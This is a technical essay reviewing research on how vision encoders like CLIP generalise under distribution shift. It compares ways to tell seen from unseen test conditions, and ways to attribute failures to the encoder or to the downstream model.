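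In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs plus selected parts of DomainNet. DomainNet shows the same classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw images, which are very simple drawings. They kept the total number of training images similar across models. Every model then classified the same sketches, choosing from all of DomainNet's class names.

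| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The four other styles, sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

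Adding four other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, even though none of the added images came from the sketch collection. Some of these styles were closer to sketches than others, and the gains differed widely when Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time. How new a domain is therefore depends on how similar the closest training images are, as well as on whether the domain itself is missing from the training data.

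Training on sketches of some DomainNet classes slightly reduced accuracy on the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut: if all the sketches in training show cats or cars, a model can learn that a sketch must be a cat or a car, and then misclassify a sketch of a dog. To test this, they trained on sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by about eight points. This is consistent with a shortcut, although the new sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch instead of DomainNet, so their style and variety also changed. The DomainNet sketches had reduced accuracy by two points or less, and clip art caused no reduction, with corresponding scores of 27.4 and 27.6 per cent.

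The failure was much worse for Quickdraw. A model trained on some Quickdraw classes along with all the other styles recognised 50.7 per cent of drawings from those classes but only 1.7 per cent from the rest. Removing the style names from the captions did not help. Kempf and colleagues found that the network's internal features for Quickdraw overlapped less with those for other styles, which could explain why learning to recognise photographed dogs did not help it recognise drawn ones. This is a correlation, though, and they did not show that increasing the overlap would fix the problem.

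These experiments used about 0.5 to 10 million training images, far fewer than the LAION studies, but the main pattern held across three base datasets and several encoder designs. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP coped so well with the 2023 pruning because it could handle new combinations of style and object, since the remaining data still paired many styles with many objects, though they say other causes are possible.

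### When the training data cover every condition

One objection is that none of this matters to users. A model that has already trained on every kind of image it will be used on does not need to generalise to new kinds, and a high score on sketches is useful however the model achieved it.

The objection is right when the set of conditions is known. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Anyone who needs a model to recognise drawings should train it on drawings. Likewise, if a factory uses cubes in only twelve colours, the encoder should train on all twelve, and the relevant test is then one of seen shifts.

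The same score is weaker evidence about conditions nobody collected data on. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if its designers cannot list or bound the shifts that may occur, and argue that no method whose coverage is fixed at design time can cover such a deployment. Uselis and colleagues found that even in a dataset as large as LAION-400M, many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent. A missing pair need not cause a failure, but an encoder can perform very badly on a new combination, as with Quickdraw.

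Gains from familiar material may also be narrow. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Olmo 3, on reworded versions of half the problems in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training, but did not rise on a related benchmark. The model scored close to chance on that benchmark, which makes it a weak control. In their other comparisons, however, training on one kind of problem also mostly failed to improve accuracy on other kinds.

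The success of web-trained models can't be attributed to exposure alone. Li and colleagues instead changed the test images, inventing distortions that web images are unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third alternates bright and dark squares. In a CLIP encoder's feature space, these images were further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (a distance of about 70 against 40). Models also performed worse on them, but that is weaker evidence of novelty, since a distortion can also lower performance by hiding more of the object.

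The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants in most conditions, so they can handle at least some distortions that they probably never trained on. Further training on the distortions still made a large difference, raising one large CLIP-based model's accuracy from 25 to 67 per cent on the sticker images and from 88 to 98 per cent on the checkerboard images.

The developer of a household robot cannot list every object and lighting condition the robot will meet, so the tests should include some that are new to the encoder. With a web-trained encoder, the developer has to create that novelty by filtering a domain out of the training data or by inventing images that the web is unlikely to contain.

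## Sorting test examples when the training data cannot be controlled

Most evaluators receive a finished encoder, so they cannot remove drawings from its training data and retrain it, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with CLIP. A test made only of invented distortions would leave out most of the images that users care about. But evaluators can sort the images in an ordinary test set by how familiar each one is likely to be to the encoder. They can search the encoder's training data for similar images, score how well the encoder already matches each image to its correct label, or set a recognition threshold for each model and count the images that pass it. The last two methods infer familiarity from the encoder's output rather than its training data, so they can misclassify a difficult image as unfamiliar.

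### Similarity to training images and alignment with the label

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared the first two methods in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* In domain generalisation, a model trains on some kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on another kind, such as sketches. Many recent approaches fine-tune CLIP, so the test may involve only a shift that CLIP has already seen. Teterwak and colleagues used an open version of CLIP whose training set, LAION-400M, is public and so can be searched.

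For each test image I, they found the closest training image I_k and used the same cosine measure as Mayilvahanan and colleagues:

similarity(I, I_k) = f_I(I) · f_I(I_k) / ( ‖f_I(I)‖ × ‖f_I(I_k)‖ )

Here f_I is the image encoder. The alignment score replaces the training image with the correct label:

alignment(I, T) = f_I(I) · f_T(T) / ( ‖f_I(I)‖ × ‖f_T(T)‖ )

T is a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and f_T is the text encoder. Both scores come from the encoder as it was before fine-tuning.

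The team then grouped the test images by score and measured a fine-tuned model's accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose only slightly with similarity, but rose from almost zero to almost perfect with alignment. When they split five test sets at a similarity of 0.86, accuracy averaged 76 per cent on the more similar images and 70 per cent on the rest. In one of the five, accuracy was higher on the less similar images.

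One weakness of the search is that it ignores captions. CLIP learns little about dogs from a near copy of a test sketch of a dog if the caption was the name of a shop. Fine-tuning also matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a much stronger link between similarity and accuracy, but they tested CLIP zero-shot, whereas these models had been trained further on examples of the same classes.

The comparison also favours alignment, because only the alignment formula includes the correct label. Zero-shot CLIP classifies images by the alignment score, so a high score for the correct label already makes a correct classification likely. The score still predicts accuracy after fine-tuning, which is more informative.

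### Splitting a benchmark by alignment

Teterwak and colleagues used the score to divide five datasets from DomainBed, a standard collection for domain generalisation. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet vary in image style, VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, and TerraIncognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations.

1. They discarded images with a score below 0.15, because too many had the wrong label. In samples of 100 images per dataset with scores between 0.10 and 0.15, the share of wrong labels ranged from 5 to 34 per cent.
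2. They discarded images above 0.40, which often contain the label in writing. CLIP can read, and the test was meant to measure visual recognition. This step removed at most 0.15 per cent of any dataset.
3. They divided the remaining images at 0.21, the score at which accuracy began to rise markedly. They call this choice somewhat subjective, and published the scores so that others can divide the images elsewhere.

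They named the well-aligned group DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and the poorly aligned group DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). The table compares CLIPood, the best single method overall, with a model that also trained on part of the test domain. The last row gives the average over the first four datasets.

| Dataset | CLIPood, well aligned | Target-trained, well aligned | CLIPood, poorly aligned | Target-trained, poorly aligned |
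|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 78.9% | 81.6% | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| OfficeHome | 90.9% | 88.5% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
| PACS | 97.7% | 97.8% | 87.2% | 92.9% |
| VLCS | 92.5% | 93.8% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 63.5% | 93.4% | 19.9% | 83.2% |
| Average | 84.7% | 91.0% | 57.1% | 75.8% |
| Average without TerraIncognita | 90.0% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 74.0% |

On average, CLIPood trails the target-trained model by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and by 18.7 points on poorly aligned ones. Much of this difference comes from TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera dataset. Without it, the gap on poorly aligned images shrinks to about 7.6 points, and on OfficeHome CLIPood does slightly better than the target-trained model. Poor alignment does not fully explain the failure on TerraIncognita, since CLIPood is 30 points behind even on that dataset's well-aligned images.

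The target-trained model also does worse on poorly aligned images, even though it was trained on their domain. Excluding TerraIncognita, it scores about 16 points lower on them than on well-aligned images, compared with about 24 points lower for CLIPood. Much of CLIPood's drop could therefore come from images that are mislabeled or hard for any model.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP learned in pre-training and add little through fine-tuning. Part of the evidence is that CLIPood does no better on poorly aligned images than a combination of two older methods, which scored 57.2 per cent. But CLIPood improved on zero-shot CLIP by 9 points on poorly aligned images, compared with 6 on well-aligned ones. On PACS, it corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 errors on poorly aligned images and introduced 15 new ones. On well-aligned images, it corrected 70 errors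 and introduced 179. Fine-tuning therefore helped more on poorly aligned images, where CLIP was weakest, though it left most of CLIP's errors there uncorrected.

### What a low alignment score can mean

The name "out-of-pretraining" implies that the encoder never trained on such images, but alignment measures only how the encoder responds to them. A low score has at least four possible causes. If an evaluator sorts images by how well CLIP handles them, models built on CLIP are partly guaranteed to do badly on the low-scoring group, so using their poor performance as evidence about unseen data is circular.

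- The image is unseen: the training data contain nothing like it.
- The encoder trained on similar images but learned them badly, for instance because their captions did not mention the object.
- The object is small in the frame. Teterwak and colleagues measured object size with a detector and found that alignment rose with size in every dataset except TerraIncognita. Among the poorly aligned car pictures, for example, were street scenes dominated by historic buildings.
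- The label is wrong. The filter at 0.15 left many errors in place: between 0.15 and 0.20, 23 per cent of sampled labels were wrong in TerraIncognita, 12 per cent in OfficeHome and 11 per cent in DomainNet.

Several of the study's results suggest that many poorly aligned images are not unseen. The team found exact duplicates of test images in LAION-400M, and the PACS test domains were more similar to their nearest LAION images than to the other PACS domains. In PACS and VLCS, the poorly aligned group consists mostly of the class "person". Pictures of people are common on the web, so the poor alignment is more likely due to captions seldom calling someone simply "a person".

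Zero-shot CLIP also classified 81 per cent of the poorly aligned PACS images correctly. This can happen because the split depends only on the score for the correct label, while classification depends on how that score compares with the scores for other labels. Suppose two sketches both show dogs (the figures here are invented). The first scores 0.20 for "dog" and 0.16 for "horse", so CLIP classifies it correctly, but its lower "dog" score makes it count as out-of-pretraining. The second scores 0.24 for "dog" and 0.26 for "horse", so it counts as in-pretraining even though CLIP gets it wrong.

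The filter can also remove images that the test is meant to find. About nine in ten of the sampled VLCS images that scored between 0.10 and 0.15 had correct labels, but the filter discarded everything in that range. Some of those images may have scored low because they were new to the encoder.

Teterwak and colleagues applied the same split to DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. A classifier built on it scored 87 per cent on the well-aligned OfficeHome images and 59 per cent on the poorly aligned ones, close to the 91 and 60 per cent for the CLIP version. The team attributes such agreement between encoders to similar web data. But small objects and wrong labels would produce the same pattern whatever the encoders had trained on, so the agreement does not show that the training data is the cause.

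The paper already answers part of the objection. It makes no assumption about how alignment arose, and argues that how well an encoder learned its data matters more than whether the data included similar images. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict accuracy, because a developer can use the score to find which images will cause errors without knowing what produced the score.

Whether the encoder has seen an image depends on the contents of its training data, not on how well the image is aligned. A sketch with an exact copy in LAION can be poorly aligned, and a purple cube that appears in no training image can be well aligned if the encoder generalises to it. Sorting by alignment would then put the cube in the "in-pretraining" group and the sketch in the group meant to test generalisation. That group would therefore exclude the encoder's successes on new material and include its failures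 on familiar material. "Poorly aligned" is a more accurate name for the images in it than "unseen" or "out-of-pretraining".

### A recognition threshold for each model

A cut-off that suits one encoder, such as 0.21, may not suit another, because different models' scores are on different scales. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate cut-off for each model. Its benchmark, OODConceptBench, covers 560 short phrases in seven categories, including recent or dated things, fictional objects, culturally specific items, unusual viewpoints, and images whose written text conflicts with what they show. The images come from web searches and image generators.

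A model m recognises concept a in image x if

s_m(x, a) > τ_m

where s_m is the cosine between the image and the phrase "a photo of" followed by the concept. The threshold τ_m comes from 2,000 ordinary images of digits, pets and common objects. For each of these, the evaluator finds the highest similarity to any of the benchmark's phrases, then sorts the 2,000 values and takes the 1,901st. A new image from the same background sources then has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold for any phrase. The resulting thresholds range from about 0.10 for one model to 0.58 for another, so a single cut-off for all of them would have been meaningless.

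The full set, L1, has 30,752 images. The harder subset, L2, has 14,285 images that a CLIP model matched poorly to their assigned phrases. Across 37 models, recognition rates ranged from 1.3 to 79.8 per cent on L1 and from 0.5 to 59.6 per cent on L2. The table gives averages by release year.

| Release year | Models | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
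| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Recognition did not rise steadily with release year, but the yearly groups are too uneven to show a trend in the technology. Two models in the 2023 group, trained at the smaller scales of a data-selection project called DataComp, scored 0.5 and 10.6 per cent on L2. Without them, the 2023 average would be about 46 per cent, slightly below the 2022 average. The 2025 group consists of four versions of one model, SigLIP 2. None of the 37 models is a chatbot-style model that answers questions about images.

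The low L2 average for 2021 is also partly due to the filtering, which was all done by one CLIP model, ViT-B/32. The 2021 group consists of this model and four other OpenAI CLIP models. L2 contains only images that ViT-B/32 gave a similarity score below 0.3031 with the assigned phrase, and the model's threshold for recognising an image is 0.2949. If both steps used the same wording, it could recognise an L2 image only when the score fell between these two values. It recognised 15 per cent of L2, while three models of similar size trained on LAION data recognised 38 to 42 per cent. The rise on L2 from 2021 to 2022 therefore partly reflects how the benchmark was built. L1 is a fairer basis for comparing years because its filters did not use the assigned phrase, though the same CLIP model applied them.

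All 37 models scored lower on L2 than on L1. Luo and colleagues present this as evidence that the difficulty carries over to models that took no part in the filtering. It does, but label errors could be part of the reason. The team checked for damaged files but left ordinary web-search errors to the later filters. The last filter keeps the images that match their phrases worst, so it may have concentrated these errors in L2 instead of removing them. Web-search images make up 48 per cent of L1 and 62 per cent of L2, which is consistent with this explanation, although real photographs may simply be harder.

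Membership of L2 is also sensitive to the settings. Changing the first filter's threshold by up to 5 per cent in either direction gave subsets ranging from about 5,000 to 16,800 images. The threshold rule does not compare the correct concept with similar ones, so an image can count as recognised even if another phrase matches it better.

The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Uses the correct label? | What a low score establishes |
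|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | The training images | No | No close match in the searched data, as measured by one encoder |
| Alignment score | The encoder's image and text vectors | Yes | A weak match between the image and its label |
| Recognition threshold | The same vectors and a set of ordinary images | Yes | A match too weak to stand out from those of unrelated images |

### Using what developers disclose

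An evaluator can check a split against training records where these exist. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts test examples for image-text models that answer questions. It takes street scenes and everyday photographs with labelled objects, and uses two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to flag objects whose names match the image poorly. About 18,000 yes-or-no questions concern objects that both models flagged, and 22,000 concern objects that only one flagged. Replacing one or both scoring models changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points. Using two scoring models reduces dependence on one model's peculiarities, but all the scoring models learned by matching images with text and may share weaknesses.

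To find out whether the flagged material was new, Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models whose developers had disclosed their training data. All 50 had trained on images from COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, which the models had mostly not trained on, so a direct search would have found almost no overlap. The team therefore applied the same flagging rules to COCO's training images and looked up every caption, question and description that each model had received with those images. A flagged object counted as overlap if any of these texts mentioned it:

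overlap rate = flagged image-object pairs mentioned in training ÷ all flagged pairs

With 95 per cent confidence, the rate was at most 5 per cent for 49 of the 50 models, but at most 2 per cent for only 27. The flagged training and validation images had very similar distributions in a statistical comparison, so Lin and colleagues applied the result to the benchmark itself.

This is better evidence than a low score alone, but it shows only that the training texts did not name the objects. The objects were still in the training images, because the images used in the check came from the models' training data. The same kinds of object also appear in other images, and in the separate data used to pretrain the models' vision encoders. For example, the caption of a beach photograph with a bicycle at its edge may mention only the beach, but the encoder may have been trained on many images of bicycles.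 Many of the 50 models also belong to the same families, so their results are not 50 independent confirmations.

Lin and colleagues could assess closed models only by their performance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92 per cent on ordinary questions to 65 per cent on those that both scorers had flagged, and Gemini's fell from 91 to 64 per cent (both models have since been superseded). Because two open models had shown similar losses, the team inferred that the flagged material was out-of-distribution for the closed models too. The circularity objection applies fully here, since small or partly hidden objects would lower every model's accuracy regardless of its training data. The standard for "similar" was also loose. It allowed a difference of 7 points, and GPT-4o's loss differed from the open models' average by about 5.

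*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from another field, tests methods that infer which variables cause which from a table of measurements. Some of these methods are pretrained on large numbers of artificial causal systems, and their developers document the kinds of system used. The evaluators could therefore sort test categories by whether each method's documented training covered them. This split differs between methods but does not depend on their scores, so a drop in performance outside the documented range is not built into the test.

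The pretrained methods' relative lead shrank only modestly on categories outside their documented training. This suggests that overlap between training and test data is not the main source of their lead, but the documentation covers only the properties that someone thought to record. FoundCause was the strongest method on artificial data without experimental interventions, with an F1 score of 0.62. (F1 combines the share of predicted causal links that are correct with the share of true links found.) On real datasets it scored 0.21, and a different method led. The size of the drop is uncertain because experts supplied the reference answers for many of the real datasets, and those answers may contain errors.

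Li and colleagues also point out that any public test can become training data for later models. They released half of their 1,200 test systems and kept the rest for future rounds. They also used a fixed format so that new systems can be added.

### A procedure for closed models

The evaluator of a closed model often sees only its text output, and so can neither search its training data nor compute its alignment scores. The following steps combine the usable parts of these methods for a test of whether the model can locate a cube with an unusual surface.

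1. Record what the developer has disclosed about the training data, including the date when collection ended. Mark each test condition as documented present, documented absent or unknown. Most will be unknown.
2. Take new photographs in pairs that differ only in the condition of interest, such as a plain red cube and a cube with a pattern invented for the test, in the same place and under the same light. Keep the cube's size in the frame and the wording of the question the same. New photographs rule out sample contamination, but not domain contamination.
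3. Ask people to check every label and answer the same questions before any model processes the images. This removes wrong labels and gives a measure of difficulty.
4. Search public web datasets for each condition, and score the images with at least two open encoders that learned in different ways. Many close matches make it likely that the closed model has trained on similar images. An absence of matches is weaker evidence, because the developer may have used other data.
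5. Choose any thresholds in advance, on separate images. Never sort the test images by the closed model's own answers.
6. Compare the closed model's loss between the paired images with the losses of people and of an open model that has trained on the invented pattern. Suppose the closed model falls from 95 to 70 per cent, people from 98 to 97, and the open model from 94 to 91 (invented figures). Unfamiliarity is then a plausible explanation. If the open model also fell to about 70 per cent, the pattern would probably be making the cube hard to locate even for a model that knows it.
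7. Describe the condition by the evidence for it, for example "no close match in LAION-400M" or "poorly aligned in two open encoders", and use "unseen" only if the training records support it. Keep some photographs unpublished and unsubmitted for the next model, since the developer may keep any image sent to the current one.

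## Finding whether the encoder or the downstream model failed

When a system fails under a shift, its developer has to decide whether to repair the encoder or the downstream model. Retraining a small downstream model takes little computation, while training a new encoder can take thousands of hours. A low success rate with the purple cubes does not show which of the two failed.

### The retraining test

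The usual test keeps the encoder and replaces the downstream model. Here the source is the set of conditions the downstream model trained on, and the target is the shifted set.

1. Measure the original system's error on labelled target examples.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a new downstream model of the same type on other labelled target examples.
3. Compare the two downstream models on the same target test examples.
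4. For reference, train the whole system, encoder included, on the target training examples.

The comparison rests on a split of the target error. Let R_T(f) be the error of downstream model f on target data with the encoder held fixed. Let f_S be the model trained on source data, and f* the model with the lowest target error among all models of the chosen type. Adding and subtracting R_T(f*) gives

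R_T(f_S) = R_T(f*) + [ R_T(f_S) − R_T(f*) ]

R_T(f*) is the representation error, the lowest error that any downstream model of this type could reach with this encoder. The term in brackets is the downstream excess, the additional error of the model trained on source data. It cannot be negative because f* is, by definition, at least as good as f_S.

f* is unknown, so the test uses the retrained model in its place. The retrained model can be worse than f* but not better, so the test can overstate the representation error but, apart from chance variation, cannot understate it. A large improvement after retraining is therefore stronger evidence than a small one.

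Suppose a classifier predicts which of nine zones of the arena holds the cube. It is wrong on 4 per cent of images when the cube is a familiar colour and on 30 per cent when it is purple. The table gives invented error rates on purple cubes for two possible outcomes of the test.

| Trained on purple cubes | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original system) | 30% | 30% |
| Downstream model only | 7% | 26% |
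| Whole system | 5% | 5% |

With encoder A, the representation error is at most 7 per cent and the downstream excess is at least 23 points, so the developer can keep the encoder and retrain the classifier. With encoder B, retraining the classifier removes only 4 points of error and leaves 26. The fully retrained system has an error of 5 per cent, so purple cubes are not inherently hard to locate, and a better encoder could remove up to 21 of those 26 points.

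Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran this test on datasets from DomainBed. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training domains and froze it. They then trained a new linear classifier on images from the training and test domains, holding out the images used for evaluation. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 per cent over the best existing methods, and usually came close to that of a network trained end to end on all the domains. Most of the loss was therefore downstream excess. To check whether a linear classifier would succeed on any large enough representation, they also tried the network as it was before fine-tuning. The new classifier did not reliably do well, which rules out that explanation.

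### Labels, model type and what to retrain

With few target labels, the retrained model may do badly even if the representation is good. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) splits the error of 169 image encoders in a similar way, without any distribution shift. For the best recent encoders, the largest part of the error came from training the downstream model on limited data. A classifier using the SwAV encoder reached 76 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with all the training labels, but 37 per cent with three labels per class. With another encoder, MSN, the figures were 74 and 63 per cent. A test with three labels per class would make SwAV's representation look much worse than MSN's, although SwAV's is slightly better when labels are plentiful.

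A tester can check whether a shortage of labels is raising the error by repeating the test with more and more labels. If the error is still falling at the largest number, the representation error is lower than the measured error. The tester can also train a downstream model on equally few source labels and test it on source data. If its error is 10 per cent instead of the usual 4, about 6 points come from the shortage of labels.

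The result also depends on the type of downstream model. A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, so it will miss a position that depends on the product of two of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that its accuracy is only a lower bound on what the representation allows. But a more powerful model is not always better, because a large enough network could learn the whole task from raw pixels. The representation error would then be close to zero even if the encoder had simply passed the pixels on. The test should use the kind of model that the finished system will use, plus a stronger one to check whether the representation contains the information in a less accessible form.

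Retraining the whole network cannot replace step 2 because it also changes the encoder. If performance improved, you could not tell whether the encoder or the downstream model had been at fault.

### How a lossy encoder turns covariate shift into concept shift

An encoder is lossy if it gives different inputs the same code. Let a and b be images of a cube in the same place at two different rotations. The finger should push from the left for a (label 1) and from the right for b (label 0). An encoder that doesn't encode the cube's rotation outputs the same code z for both.

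In the source data, a is nine times as common as b, and in the target data b is nine times as common as a. Each image still has its old label, so this is a covariate shift. But the downstream model receives only z, and for that code

P(1|z) = [ P(1|a) P(a) + P(1|b) P(b) ] / [ P(a) + P(b) ]

This is (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) / 1 = 0.9 in the source data and (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) / 1 = 0.1 in the target data. The most likely answer for the same code therefore changes, which is a concept shift for the downstream model.

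Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general form of this formula, with integrals over all inputs that share a code. They note that P(y|z) is sure to stay the same under every covariate shift only if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the input can always be recovered from the code. They also prove a bound on the target error:

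target error ≤ reweighted source error + M × support gap + η

The reweighting gives more weight to codes that are more common in the target. M is the largest possible loss on one example, and the support gap measures how much of the target falls on codes that are rare or absent in the source. η is the extra target error due to information the encoder discarded. A tester can estimate everything except η from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

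In the example, the best source model always answers 1, so it is wrong 10 per cent of the time on source data and 90 per cent on target data. Both datasets contain only the code z, so the reweighted source error is 0.1 and the support gap is zero. The third term, η, is 0.8, which brings the total to the true target error of 0.9. Without target labels, the developer would see only the source error of 0.1.

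An encoder that kept the rotation would have prevented the whole failure here, but the retraining test makes the downstream model look responsible for most of it. A model retrained on target data answers 0 and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the split gives a representation error of 10 points and a downstream excess of 80.

One of Johansson and colleagues' examples is more extreme. In a version adapted to the arena, the classifier must identify which side a cube is on. In the source, every red cube is on the left and every blue cube is on the right, while in the target the sides are swapped. With an encoder that keeps only colour, the classifier can reach perfect accuracy on the source but then has zero accuracy on the target. Retraining the classifier on the target alone restores perfect accuracy, because colour still predicts the side, in reverse. The test would therefore wrongly rule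 out the encoder as the cause, even though it has lost the cube's position, the only information the task requires.

The remedy is to retrain one downstream model on source and target data together, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with their classifier, and test it on both. With equal amounts of source and target data, the error in both examples would be 50 per cent for the lossy encoder and zero for an encoder that kept the missing factor. The joint test is also closer to practice, because users rarely want a system that handles purple cubes but no longer handles red ones.

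### What fine-tuning does to seen and unseen

Fine-tuning, as noted earlier, gives the encoder a second training set and can overwrite part of what it learned from the first.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with training a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, using ten datasets with distribution shifts. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than the linear classifier on familiar data (85 against 83 per cent) but lower accuracy on shifted data (59 against 66 per cent). The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training examples much more than those of other inputs, so the classifier adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the others.

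A system with two inputs shows how this happens. Its output is v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the encoder's weights and v is the downstream model. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, v starts at 0, and every training example has x₂ = 0.

- With a frozen encoder, training sets v to 2, which is correct for every input, including those with a non-zero x₂.
- With fine-tuning in very small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Nothing changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is then 1.25 instead of 2.

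Retraining v on the new inputs alone would set it to 2 and remove the error, which would suggest that the downstream model had failed. But the output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would then be 3.2 instead of 2. No single v gives the right output for both kinds of input, and only the joint test shows this.

Fine-tuning can also make the features themselves less useful. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization*, fine-tuned CLIP on photographs and saved several versions during training. For each version, they froze the encoder and trained a new linear classifier on sketches. Accuracy was lower for later versions, so the representation error for sketches had grown. This is compatible with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose network needed fine-tuning before its features were good enough and trained on several image styles. CLIP already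 had good features for sketches, and fine-tuning on photographs did nothing to preserve them.

Whether fine-tuning helped or hurt accuracy depended on the shift. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 62 to 71 per cent on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs, but fell from 78 to 65 per cent on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning outperformed a frozen encoder when the shift was very small or the pretrained features were weak.

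Both teams tested ways to limit the loss. Kumar and colleagues trained the linear classifier first and then fine-tuned the whole network, so that fine-tuning would change the encoder less. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 10 points higher on shifted data and 1 point higher on familiar data. Tan and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned encoders. When the fine-tuned encoder counted for 40 per cent of the average, mean accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 63.5 per cent, compared with 58.3 for the original CLIP and 53.8 after full fine-tuning.

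A report on a fine-tuned encoder should state separately whether each condition was in the pretraining data and whether it was in the fine-tuning data. Conditions that appeared only in pretraining are still classified as seen shifts, but they need a new test, such as comparing the generalisation score before and after fine-tuning.

Unlike a frozen encoder, one trained from scratch on the task has the same training data as the policy. Every condition new to the policy is therefore also new to the encoder, so seen shifts cannot occur.

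### A dispute over pretrained encoders in model-based reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, the system learns to predict the next state and the reward, and can use these predictions to plan or practise. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) found that pretrained encoders did not make such systems more robust. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) also found no benefit under mild shifts, but found a large benefit under other shifts.

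| | Schneider and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten, covering movement, handling objects and navigation | Two: picking up an object, and driving |
| Algorithms | DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
| Pretrained encoders | CLIP, DINOv2, VC-1 and others, all frozen | CLIP and DINOv2, each frozen, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned |
| Shifts | New values of factors that varied in training | The same kind, plus changes in factors that stayed constant in training |
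| Training runs per setting | Four to six | Three |

Schneider and colleagues varied colours, sizes, shapes, objects or positions, depending on the task. They trained on 80 per cent of the variations and tested on the rest. In the control tasks, for example, the background colour changed and body parts were up to 30 per cent larger or smaller. Encoders trained from scratch did better than the pretrained ones in most comparisons, on both familiar variations and held-out ones. Even autoencoders trained on images from the same tasks did worse.

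Jones and colleagues first repeated this kind of test with new objects in slightly new positions. The encoder trained from scratch again did best, and performance fell by only 4.7 per cent on average across all models. They then gave the table a darker wood texture than the one used throughout training. In the driving task, where the weather was clear in training, they added fog and rain, and then darkness as well. The results table shows how much performance each model lost, relative to its performance in familiar conditions.

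| Change | Encoder trained from scratch | Pretrained encoder with the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture, objects and positions | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Cloud, fog and rain | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Darkness with fog or rain | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

A loss above 100 per cent means that the policy did worse than random actions. The last column shows the best of six pretrained versions, which makes them look somewhat better than they are, especially with only three runs each. But frozen and partly fine-tuned encoders generally lost much less performance than the one trained from scratch.

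Severity alone does not explain the disagreement well. Jones and colleagues define a "hard" shift as a change in something that stayed constant in training, which describes the shift's kind, not its size. Going from light to darker wood is a modest visual change, yet the policy with the scratch-trained encoder failed completely. In the driving task, this policy lost 79 per cent in the milder weather and only 8 points more in the harsher conditions. Severity mattered more for frozen DINOv2, whose loss rose from 6 to 33 per cent.

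The kind of shift fits the results better than its size does. An encoder trained with many background colours can learn to ignore background colour, including new colours, but training with a single table texture doesn't teach it to ignore texture. However, neither study made a very large change to a factor that had varied in training, so the results don't fully separate the effects of size and kind. To separate these effects, an experimenter could train one group of agents with a single table texture and another with many, then test both on textures close to and far from those in training.

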